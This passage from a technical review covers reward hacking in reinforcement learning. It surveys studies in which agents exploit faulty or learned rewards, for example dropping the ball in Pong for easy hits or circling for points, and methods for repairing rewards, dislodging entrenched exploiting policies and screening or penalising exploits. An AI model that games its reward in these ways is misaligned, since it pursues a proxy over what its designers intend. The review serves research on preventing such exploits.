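An earlier version provides good evidence that the demonstrations mattered. Osei had put them in the same replay buffer as ordinary experience, and new transitions silently overwrote them. The agent's deliveries then fell back towards the uncorrected level. If that buffer also held 10,000 transitions, the last demonstrations would have disappeared after about 250 episodes, before exploration had fallen to its minimum. Osei fixed this by keeping the demonstrations in a separate buffer that nothing could overwrite.

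This suggests that the robot had both a faulty reward and an exploration problem. The penalty made delivery worthwhile, but delivery takes a long chain of correct actions, while covering dirt takes only one. An agent trained with the penalty but without demonstrations might stop covering dirt but do little else. Training agents for the same number of episodes with the penalty, demonstrations, both, or neither would separate the two effects.

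Some of the figures also conflict. A final reading of 23 means the sensor gained 3, but the identity check lists a gain of 2 for the uncorrected agent. Perhaps the robot was still carrying a third piece, in which case both the gain and the cost should be 3. The corrected agent had a cost of 1 and no covered dirt, so it finished with an undelivered piece, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment. The identity follows from counting, so it doesn't depend on these numbers, but the check is weak evidence that the software matches the proof.

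Osei acknowledges testing only one layout and reports one final policy of each kind. The two hand-written policies show that the sensor fault also occurs on other layouts. Over 20 random layouts, a policy that always covers dirt averaged a final reading of 24.0 with no deliveries, while the honest policy averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. Whether the correction works on other layouts is unknown.

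### Learned rewards in Atari

People may recognise an exploit even when nobody can write a program to detect it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large test of this idea with a value-based agent. The agent, a version of DQN that also learned from demonstrations, played nine games without seeing the score. A second network learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, covering less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the hidden game score, which let the researchers measure errors in the learned reward.

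This system calculated rewards with the current reward network each time the agent sampled a batch, rather than storing them in the replay buffer, so every correction immediately applied to old experience.

To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a fixed reward should have been easier to learn from than a changing one. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* they did much worse, and the learned reward rose as the real score collapsed. The reward network had been accurate enough for the behaviour of the agent it was trained alongside, but the new agent found behaviour that received too much reward.

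With continuing feedback, such exploits didn't last. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, the comparisons favored other clips, and the reward network learned to rate the exploit lower. Scores still dipped temporarily in some runs. The frozen reward failed in games where the agent could exploit small errors in the timing of rewards.

Real people introduced their own errors. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.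 These pits resemble exploits of badly designed progress bonuses, although the people had been told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

Learning a whole reward from comparisons discards whatever the designer got right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the proxy and learns only a correction, g:

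repaired reward = proxy + g

Each round trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, and collects judgements about which of two episodes is better. A neural network then fits g to all the judgements so far.

When the proxy ranks two episodes wrongly, the correction can either raise the reward for the better episode or lower it for the worse one. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most exploits arise where the proxy reward is too high. It adds two penalties to the usual loss for fitting preferences. If the original proxy ranks a pair correctly, the penalty keeps the correction g close to zero for both episodes. If it ranks them wrongly, the penalty applies only to the better episode, which leaves g free to lower the reward for the worse one. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

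A one-step task with made-up numbers shows why this helps:

| Option | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 (the reference policy's choice) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |

The agent first chooses option 1, and a person judges option 2 to be better. Lowering the reward for option 1 below 1 gives option 3 the highest reward, so a single comparison leads the agent to the best choice. Raising the reward for option 2 above 10 would also match the person's judgement, but the agent would then copy the reference policy.

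The method can also stop too soon. If a fourth option had a proxy reward of 2 and an intended reward of 9, the agent would still move to option 3, which beats the reference policy. The proxy already ranks option 3 and the reference policy correctly, so the method would make no further correction and the agent would never try option 4. The study gives a similar example and proposes additional exploration, but its main experiments omit this step because the calculation is impractical with neural networks.

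The study tested the method on versions of the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks used by Pan and colleagues, and on the tomato garden. After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where the method tied with learning a reward from scratch. The first results used three random seeds. In a later comparison with nine seeds, the method was significantly better than every alternative, in at least one round, in all tasks except traffic.

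Results hardly changed when the reference policy was randomly initialised, which suggests that the comparisons depend more on contrast than on the quality of that policy. However, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato garden when it started from a random reward function, so the proxy did need to contain some useful information.

Learning a reward from scratch produced a new loop in that garden. After 1,800 comparisons that always ranked visiting more tomatoes above visiting fewer, the learned reward function rewarded the agent every time it entered a cell with a tomato. The intended reward counts only the first visit. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato, much as Marklund and colleagues' theory would predict.

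All the comparisons were simulated from the intended reward. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic and the tomato garden, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the COVID task. At the 750 judgements an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for their short clips, one COVID round would take a person more than eight hours, and comparing whole simulated outbreaks would surely be slower. In the tomato garden, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the judgements, so that pairs previously judged correctly 90% of the time were judged correctly only 75% of the time.

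New agents trained on the final repaired rewards generally did well, and better than those trained on the frozen Atari rewards. But in the insulin task, performance eventually declined when training continued well beyond the length used during the repair. The study recommends retraining for the same number of steps as in the repair. This limits the risk, but a repaired reward may still be safe only for an agent about as strong as the one that helped find its faults.

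Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried to avoid repeated training. Language models propose a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown, and a person or another model compares imagined outcomes described by them. The resulting rewards ranked episodes more accurately than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Giving a model even a very detailed description of the goal often didn't help it write a better reward than giving it none.

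However, the 500 test episodes for each task came from agents training on the intended reward. They may contain few of the exploits that an agent would find by training on the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' ranking test therefore can't replace training an agent on the learned reward and watching what it does.

The repair experiments don't show whether a value-based agent can stop using an exploit once the reward is corrected. They used PPO, and each round started from the reference policy's weights, except in the tomato garden, where it started from random weights, so no agent had to unlearn the exploit it found in the previous round.

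## Moving a trained agent off a bad policy

After a designer corrects a reward, training usually continues with the agent's parameters, stored experience and exploration rate from training on the faulty reward. Any of these can keep the agent on its old policy.

### A correction that changes nothing

Young and Sutton never change the reward during training, but the numbers in their two-policy task, where either path can sustain itself, are simple enough to work out what would happen if it did change. The calculation below is not from their paper.

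Suppose going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. The agent correctly goes right, but a designer then mistakenly adds a bonus of 4 for the first step to the left.

| Stage | Current policy | Left looks worth | Right looks worth | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | Right | −1 | 2 | Right |
| Bonus added | Right | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 | Left |
| Values refitted | Left | 4 + 0 = 4 | −1 | Left |
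| Bonus removed | Left | 0 | −1 | Left |

The first and last rows have the same reward but different policies. Once the agent goes left, fitting the value of D overwrites what it had learned about C on the right-hand path, because the two states share a value estimate.

If the bonus for going left is b, an agent on the right path switches to the left only if b exceeds 3, and an agent on the left path switches back only if b falls below −1. Removing the bonus sets b to 0, so an agent on the left path stays there. A temporary penalty of more than 1 for going left would move it to the right path, where it would stay after the penalty ended.

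Ordinary exploration does not help much, since ε still has to exceed 1/2 for right to look better. With ε = 0.05, the agent earns 2 in one episode out of 40 and still estimates the value of right as −0.925. These figures apply when the agent fits complete returns. If it bootstraps, errors in the shared estimates also enter the targets, and ε has to exceed about 0.73.

A tabular learner would recover. Its estimate for right is still 2 from before the bonus, because going left doesn't change that estimate. Its estimate for left starts at 4 and shrinks by 5% per episode at a learning rate of 0.05, so it falls below 2 after 14 episodes. But a table doesn't help if the agent has never learned the value of the better path. In Jueng's maze, an agent that had learned to prefer the pit at +20 would probably keep going there after the pit's reward was cut to +5, since even agents trained on +5 from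 the start went there.

The calculation shows that a bad policy can outlast a correction, but not how often this happens with neural networks. In Young and Sutton's experiment on this task, every small DQN eventually reached the better policy.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

The tabular agent above recovers in 14 episodes only if it learns just from new experience. Suppose it instead trains on random samples from a buffer of a million transitions, all from the left path and recorded while the bonus was in place. Its estimate for left then follows the average stored reward, which stays above 2 until new data have replaced half the buffer, which takes 500,000 steps.

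Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, tested a similar situation. Their environments have two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2. Once the agents had learned to head for the first, the researchers cut its reward to 1, which made the second one better. After that, training confined the agents to a zone around the first end point, but the evaluation still covered the whole environment, so the agents had to learn the new reward without forgetting the rest of the environment.

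The agents learned a model of their environment and planned with it. With a large replay buffer, one of them, DreamerV2, still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first end point long after the reward there had changed. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 there but had forgotten the reward at the second end point. The remedy was to delete the oldest sample near each new one, which removed outdated rewards but kept samples from distant parts of the environment. DreamerV2 and two other methods then performed close to optimally.

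This is direct evidence about a changed reward, but not about DQN, which has no separate reward model. DQN would train on the same mixture of old and new rewards, so a large buffer would probably make it fail too. The restricted training zone makes forgetting worse than it would be after most corrections.

A designer who can calculate the corrected reward for stored transitions doesn't need to delete them. *PEBBLE* (2021) describes a SAC agent that learns its reward from comparisons between clips and relabels its whole replay buffer whenever that reward changes. Relabelling significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged walker, with ten runs per condition. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari system also applied the current reward to stored transitions, by calculating rewards when it sampled them.

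Relabelling is impossible if the corrected reward depends on something the buffer never recorded, such as a collision that the agent's sensors missed. Relabelling also leaves the mix of experience in the buffer unchanged. In the two-policy task, a perfectly relabelled buffer of left-path episodes still gives 0 for left and −1 for right.

### Behaviour the agent has stopped trying

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on self-gathered data in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*. They used PPO to train an agent, SpireZero, on *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game whose developers keep changing its rules. The agent had been taking one card at three out of four opportunities. After an update weakened the card, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

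The researchers then restored the card's original rule. The agent turned the card down all 156 times the game offered it. With further training, it ignored the card for another 200 million decisions or so and took 400 to 500 million to regain half its former interest. Even this recovery depended on luck, since it began with the few times the game itself put a copy of the card in the agent's hand. That much training takes between half a day and two days in a fast simulator, but a physical robot could never collect so much experience.

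The mechanism is the same in SpireZero, even though SpireZero is not value-based and the researchers changed a rule rather than correcting a reward. An agent that never takes an option can't learn that the option has improved. So if a designer lowers the reward for an exploit, the agent will soon learn of the change because it performs the exploit all the time, but it may never learn of a higher reward for behaviour it has given up.

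A value-based agent at least keeps trying random actions, though usually fewer as training goes on. In Jueng's maze, lowering ε from 0.3 to DQN's final rate of 0.1 would make a particular sequence of four non-greedy moves about 80 times less likely. The agent is therefore much less likely to discover a correction made late in training.

To explore again, the agent has to reach different states, and making its actions more random may not achieve this. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents had to find a hidden path, and a small penalty for stepping off it reduced their success rate to zero. Their actions were highly random, but they moved only among cells they already knew to be safe until each episode ran out. With a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, two of the network designs succeeded in 55–60% of episodes. Two kinds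 of bonus worked about equally well, although one was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and the other only 0.3 times. The experiments did not involve correcting a reward, so expecting such a bonus to help after a correction is an extrapolation.

The designer can also supply the missing experience. Wang and colleagues made an agent take every card from one family in half of its training games, without learning directly from those forced choices. In its other games, the agent began to choose the cards itself, first one that works alone, then others that depend on it. In the two-policy task, with ε = 0.05, right-path demonstrations would have to make up about 23% of the training episodes to move the agent onto that path, or 35% if it bootstraps. After that, the agent's own data would keep it there, so the designer could remove the demonstrations. Until then they have to stay in the buffer, unlike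 the demonstrations that Osei's agent overwrote.

### Networks that stop learning

Sometimes the data are good enough but the network can't learn from them. In an extreme example from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions from a simulated four-legged runner, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still had not recovered. They call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

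In a second experiment, the researchers made an agent perform badly by updating it nine times per step. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data the failed agent had collected was adequate.

One remedy is to periodically reinitialise the last layers of the network, or all of a small network, while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games, this raised the interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of results) of SPR, a value-based agent, from 0.380 to 0.478. By the same measure, two agents on simulated control tasks improved from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Performance drops after each reset but recovers quickly because the new layers can learn from the experience in the buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer severely hurt performance.

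All these agents trained on a fixed reward. If the designer corrects the reward, the replay buffer that makes a reset work still contains the old rewards, so the designer would have to relabel it before resetting the agent. Nikishin and colleagues did not test a reset with a relabeled buffer.

Researchers now usually treat the primacy bias as part of a wider problem, loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines this as a network improving less effectively than a newly initialised one would, and says its precise cause is unknown. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have shifted their attention from early overfitting to measurable changes inside the network, such as units that no longer respond and weights that keep growing. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms and proposes a remedy for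 one of them, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning.

Loss of plasticity isn't always the main problem. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult settings the main cause of failure was unstable bootstrapped learning. Combining two remedies, resets and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network), worked worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses, so changing exploration may also change how well the network learns.

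Wang and colleagues found that long training need not damage a network. An early version of their agent, trained with large learning steps, ended up with nearly half its units inactive. With much smaller steps, a network that had already trained on 3.5 billion decisions adapted to a rule change as fast as a fresh copy. Yet this kind of agent ignored the restored card for 200 million decisions. Resetting the network would probably have achieved little, because it could still learn but had almost no data about the card.

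In SpireZero, larger steps slowed recovery after an update, so raising the learning rate may not help an agent recover faster. Step sizes typical of PPO cut the win rate of an already skilled agent from 73% to between 5% and 11%.

### Policy churn

The greedy policy in deep value-based agents changes constantly, unlike the policies discussed so far, which change too little. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changes in two agents on 15 Atari games. For a version of DQN, a single update changed that action in about 9% of states, or roughly a million changes per state over ten million updates. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

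The changes continue late in training, at about 5% of states per update, even when performance is flat. Churn persisted when the researchers fixed the data or replaced bootstrapped targets with complete returns, but fell sharply when they trained only a linear function. They think it comes from noisy updates to a network where any update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how such changes compound, as unintended shifts in the values alter the policy, which then affects the next values.

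A DQN policy with this much churn is not strictly stable, but the behaviour that matters can be. An agent playing *Pong* can keep changing its moves while the ball is far away and still win, and a boat could presumably vary its steering and still circle. Claims of stability for deep agents should therefore rest on returns, task measures and state visits over many checkpoints, because comparing greedy actions at two checkpoints would make almost any policy look unstable.

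Churn also makes the agent explore. In many of the games, DQN learned well with ε set to zero after a brief initial phase. When the researchers also removed most of the churn, by choosing actions with a copy of the network that they updated only every 120,000 frames, performance often collapsed. Churn might explain why Young and Sutton's small networks all escaped the worse path, though nobody has tested that. It also suggests that deep networks may more easily escape traps calculated for linear approximators.

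A designer can't rely on churn to undo an exploit. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimated values are already close to the best, so the agent would rarely try an alternative that looks much worse. Methods that reduce churn to make learning steadier could also remove some of the exploration that might have moved the agent off the bad policy.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Evidence after a change of reward | Main cost |
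|---|---|---|
| Relabel stored rewards | Tested with learned rewards that kept changing, in *PEBBLE* | The buffer must contain everything the new reward depends on |
| Delete old samples near new ones | Tested by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues on agents that learn a model | Needs a measure of which states are close |
| Clear the whole buffer | Inferred; small buffers got rid of old rewards but caused forgetting | Loses useful experience |
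| Restore exploration | Inferred from agents stuck under a fixed reward | Worse and possibly unsafe behaviour for a time |
| Add data from outside the policy | Inferred from Wang and colleagues' forced choices | Someone has to know and supply better behaviour |
| Reset part of the network | Inferred from Nikishin and colleagues' fixed-reward tests | Temporary drop in performance |
| Retrain from scratch | Tested with PPO in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | The full cost of training |

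Relabelling should come first where possible, because it takes little effort and most of the other remedies work poorly with the old rewards. The designer can then repeat Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment by giving the relabelled buffer to a new network. The new agent should also collect its own data, because Schaul and colleagues cite evidence that agents often fail when they learn only from another agent's experience. If the new agent learns the intended behaviour, the problem was probably in the old network, and the designer can keep the new one. If it returns to the old policy even though a good reference policy scores higher under the corrected reward, the buffer probably lacks examples of better behaviour.

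In the two-policy task, an agent with a new network and the relabelled left-path buffer would go left again. Emptying the buffer but keeping the old network would also fail, because the agent would refill the buffer with left-path episodes. With a new network, an empty buffer and completely random actions at the start, the fitted values would be −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right, and the agent would stay on the right path as exploration declined.

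Retraining from scratch is therefore the safest choice when the designer doesn't know what is keeping the policy from changing. It removes the old parameters, data and low exploration rate together, although the new agent can still get stuck for the same reasons as any other. *Replay across Experiments* (2023) reports that loading data from earlier runs into a new one takes little effort and can greatly improve performance. This would reduce the resources needed to retrain, as long as the designer relabels the old data and mixes in enough new experience.

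Whether the old agent is worth keeping also depends on how much needs correcting. When one changed card accounted for almost all of SpireZero's losses, the agent recovered in three to five hours, with about 3% of the experience it had needed to learn from scratch. After another update changed 40 cards for one character, the agent's win rate with that character fell from 55% to 21%, and training on 300 million more decisions restored only 10 of the 34 percentage points lost. This was no faster than the agent had first learned to play the character, and the agent still almost never took eight of the twelve cards that the update had made stronger.

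## Restricting what the agent learns from its reward

Sometimes a designer suspects that a reward is faulty but can't fully correct it. The exploit may be unknown, or a detector may catch only some forms of it. The designer can then limit what the agent learns from the reward, but has to rely on something else, such as data known to contain no exploits, a policy that already behaves acceptably, or an estimate of how wrong the reward could be.

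### Screening each transition

An ordinary Q-learning agent learns from every reward it receives. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose a check on each transition before it enters the replay buffer. Their method, MCVL, works with any value-based learner that uses such a buffer. Besides its action values, the agent learns a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each state and action. It first trains both on a starting set of transitions that contains no exploits. It then handles each new transition as follows:

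1. Compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, store the transition and skip the remaining steps.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both on the buffer for the same number of updates. One copy also trains on the new transition.
3. Run both copies from the same starting states and score them with the current reward model and action values.
4. If the copy that trained on the transition scores at least as high as the other, store the transition. If it scores lower, discard the transition and restart the episode.

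The score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards over n steps, plus γⁿ times the estimated value of the last state and action. In the gridworld experiments, each copy trains for 5,000 updates by default and is scored on 20 runs of 30 steps, so one check takes 10,000 updates and 1,200 simulated steps.

Suppose the starting data come from Jueng's original maze, where a pit gives −10, and someone then raises the nearest pit's reward to +20. The copy that trains on the new transition learns to go to the pit. The current reward model still predicts −10 there, so this copy scores about −8.9. The other copy goes to the goal and scores 6.4, so the agent discards the transition. But if the +20 marked a genuine new target, the scores would be the same, and the agent would not learn about it.

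### The 2ε guarantee

Suppose the score of every policy is within ε of its intended return (this ε is not the exploration rate). If learning from a transition would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, MCVL rejects it. To see why, write J for the intended return and Ĵ for the score, with subscripts + and 0 for the copies trained with and without the transition:

Ĵ₊ ≤ J₊ + ε < (J₀ − 2ε) + ε = J₀ − ε ≤ Ĵ₀

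The copy trained with the transition scores lower, so the agent discards the transition. MCVL also never rejects a transition that would raise the intended return by more than 2ε, by the same argument in reverse. Each accepted transition could still lower the intended return by up to 2ε, and the guarantee doesn't limit the total of these losses.

The guarantee is only as strong as ε is small. With exact dynamics and enough scoring runs, Opryshko and colleagues show that ε is at most

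(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × largest reward-model error + γⁿ × largest value error

With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is 15.7 times the reward error plus 0.21 times the value error. A reward model that is wrong by 0.1 somewhere can therefore allow an undetected loss of about 3.1, nearly half the return of the best policy in the maze. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because both copies share a scoring model and starting states, so many errors cancel. But errors in states that only one copy visits don't cancel, and an exploit may lead to such states.

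### How well the screen works

Opryshko and colleagues built MCVL on both DDQN, a version of DQN that uses double Q-learning, and TD3, which handles continuous actions by training a policy network alongside its action values. They tested the DDQN version on four gridworlds, including the absent-supervisor task and the tomato garden, and the TD3 version on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each robot task had an added exploit. For example, a robot arm could earn a single bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps.

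With ten random seeds per task, the ordinary learners exploited their rewards. In all seven tasks, MCVL performed comparably to an "oracle" agent trained on the intended reward. On the robots, a policy frozen after the initial training did much worse, so MCVL did more than preserve a safe starting policy.

The agents had a lot of help. In the gridworlds, the starting data came from versions of the tasks with the exploit removed. On the robots, random actions were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the bonus. A small amount of data was enough in a box-moving task, where 300 initial training steps protected every seed, but with none MCVL did no better than DDQN. Scoring also used the true dynamics of each environment. A learned model worked just as well in the box-moving task, the only one where the researchers tried it. In the tomato garden, MCVL succeeded only when its scoring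 simulation tracked which tomatoes were really watered, information that the bucket hid from the agent.

Training took 1.8 times as long as with ordinary TD3 on the robot arm, 3.0 times on a four-legged robot and 4.2 times on a running robot. The overhead depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers a check.

The researchers also tried simpler versions of the screen in the box-moving task:

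- Comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent exploitation. One update barely changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the reward model and action values already favour the exploit.
- Replacing the rewards of rejected transitions with a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The penalised transitions stayed in the buffer, where they also stopped the copies from learning the exploit, so the comparison no longer revealed it.
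- Discarding every transition with a surprising reward, without comparing copies, removed useful experience and kept the agent from reaching the best performance.

It is unclear how much the comparison of copies adds. In another experiment on all seven tasks, the researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards, without screening. This agent matched the oracle in five tasks. It failed badly in the absent-supervisor task, where nine of ten seeds did worse than the oracle's worst seed. It also failed in the tomato garden, but that comparison isn't fair because MCVL had the privileged simulation there. Only one task therefore clearly shows a benefit from screening, and much of the protection in the others may come from the exploit-free data. In one run on the four-legged robot, the agent exploited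 errors in the frozen reward model, as the agents did with the frozen rewards in Atari.

MCVL can catch an exploit that conflicts with what the reward model has already learned, but not one to which the model already assigns high reward. In CoastRunners, ordinary driving also earns points for hitting targets. A reward model trained on it would assign high reward to hitting targets, so MCVL would accept transitions from which the agent learns to circle. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe MCVL as a complement to better reward design.

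Increasing the number of supervisors in the absent-supervisor task from 1 to 10 changed only how the task looked, but it made the reward model's predictions unreliable, so MCVL detected exploits less consistently.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer with a trusted policy can penalise the agent for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this penalty can guarantee an improvement in intended return, even though nobody can observe that return.

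Their guarantee uses the correlation r between the proxy and intended rewards over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Express each return as a discounted average per step, and each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. If the proxy gain is Δ, then

intended gain ≥ (1/r) [Δ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The distance χ² is the sum of μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) over all states and actions, minus 1. Here μ(s, a) and μ₀(s, a) are the discounted shares of time that the new and trusted policies, respectively, spend taking action a in state s.

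Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in one area. If a new policy spends 2% there and is otherwise unchanged, χ² is about 0.01, and a gain in proxy reward of more than 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a gain in intended reward. If it spends 50% there, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed 2.95 standard deviations. If the new policy visits the area but the trusted policy never does, no proxy gain is enough, because the correlation tells us nothing about rewards there.

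In practice, a second network learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output gives an estimate of μ/μ₀, which determines how much to subtract from the reward. The agent then trains with PPO, so these experiments don't test a value-based learner. The results below are median intended returns over five seeds, with the same χ² measure applied either to action choices or to visits:

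| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on action choices | Penalty on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The insulin task shows why it is better to restrict which states a policy visits than which actions it chooses. A policy can act much like the trusted policy, giving only slightly less insulin at every step, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

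Penalising visits kept the agent from doing worse than the trusted policy in all four tasks. It also closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the intended reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the COVID task. These results are for the best penalty weight tried, and choosing it required measuring the intended return. A designer who can't measure that return would probably get somewhat worse results.

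### Preparing for the worst reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same correlation but calculates the exact worst case. Once both rewards are standardised under the trusted policy, the intended reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. A new policy may shift its visits in ways that don't affect the proxy return, and in the worst case this whole shift counts against the intended reward. The result is

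intended gain ≥ rΔ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Δ²)

The agent trains to maximize the right-hand side. Rearranging the two bounds shows that both are positive exactly when Δ exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). They therefore guarantee an improvement for the same policies, but can rank those policies differently. The robust objective applies a much larger penalty than the original method when the correlation is weak. At r = 0.3, its penalty weight is 3.2, compared with 0.95 for the original method in the same units. At r = 0.9, the weights are 0.48 and 0.44.

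Over five tasks with five seeds each, the robust method had better worst-case returns than the original and competitive intended returns. Better worst-case returns are expected, since the robust method trains on the worst case. Part of the improvement also arose because the original method had trained its second network too little, so its agents still visited some states and actions that the trusted policy never reached. Training that network longer improved the original method too.

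A designer still has to choose r without observing the intended reward. The study tried several values in each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the insulin task. The study also tested a version that assumes the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version shows which features leave a policy most vulnerable, but it lost some of its advantage when the intended reward included features outside the known set, such as political costs in the COVID task.

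### A test in which often no penalty weight worked

Opryshko and colleagues argue that these penalties often can't separate good behaviour from exploits. Suppose the penalty is λ times a policy's distance from a trusted policy, which has a proxy return of 10. A good policy has a proxy return of 14 at a distance of 4, and an exploit has 30 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the trusted one only if λ is below 1 and beats the exploit only if λ is above 16, so no λ selects it. If the exploit were at a distance of 30, any λ between about 0.62 and 1 would work. The penalty can therefore pick out the good policy only if the exploit is much further from the trusted policy than the good policy is.

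To see how often this happens, the researchers took three trained policies in each of their four gridworlds: the trusted policy (frozen after initial training), an exploiting policy and the oracle. They checked whether any penalty weight would rank the oracle first, using two ways of making the policies random and two distance measures, for 16 combinations across the four gridworlds. In nine of these, no weight worked for any of the ten seeds. Some weight worked for every seed in only two combinations.

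This is a rather unfair test of the method, because nobody trained an agent with the penalty. Such an agent could learn a fourth policy that improves on the trusted one without exploiting the reward, even if the oracle's policy is too far from the trusted one. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato garden, the trained agent did this, earning an intended return of 9.17, compared with 5.86 for its trusted policy. The outcome also depended heavily on how the researchers made the policies random. In the absent-supervisor task, a suitable weight existed for all ten seeds when actions followed a softmax over their values, but for only four or five seeds with ε-greedy policies.

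The test shows that a penalty may rule out the best policy if the trusted policy is far from it, but not that MCVL would do better than an agent trained with a well-chosen penalty. The two methods also need similar things from the designer, who could use the gridworld data that MCVL starts from to train a trusted policy.

### Stopping training early

Intended return often rises with the proxy return at first and then falls, as it did with longer training in *Riverraid*. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in 19.3% of their experiments on small gridworlds and randomly generated tasks. They also worked out when to stop training so that the fall is certain to be avoided.

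Recall that each reward defines a direction in the space of visit counts. Suppose the proxy and intended directions differ by an angle of at most θ, and that training is currently changing the visit counts in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle to the intended direction could then be as large as φ + θ. Once that exceeds 90°, the intended return might be falling. The designer should therefore stop as soon as

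rise in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. With θ = 30°, training has to stop once the proxy return rises at less than half the fastest possible rate.

This rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But it stops when any reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if the intended reward is still rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer's estimate of θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

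The experiments used planning methods on small tasks with known dynamics, so the researchers could calculate visit counts accurately. The theorem applies to any two policies, so a designer could also use it to compare a DQN agent's greedy policy before and after a change. The designer would have to estimate the visit counts from many sample episodes, and the estimates would be noisy.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for finding the best policy overall, rather than the best stopping point in one training run. It rewards movement of the visit counts along the proxy's direction and subtracts tan θ times the perpendicular movement. The robust objective for correlated proxies, described earlier, has the same form. Its penalty weight, √(1 − r²)/r, is the tangent of the angle whose cosine is the correlation r. The main difference is that the robust method measures movement relative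 to a trusted policy's visit counts.

### Distrusting uncertain rewards

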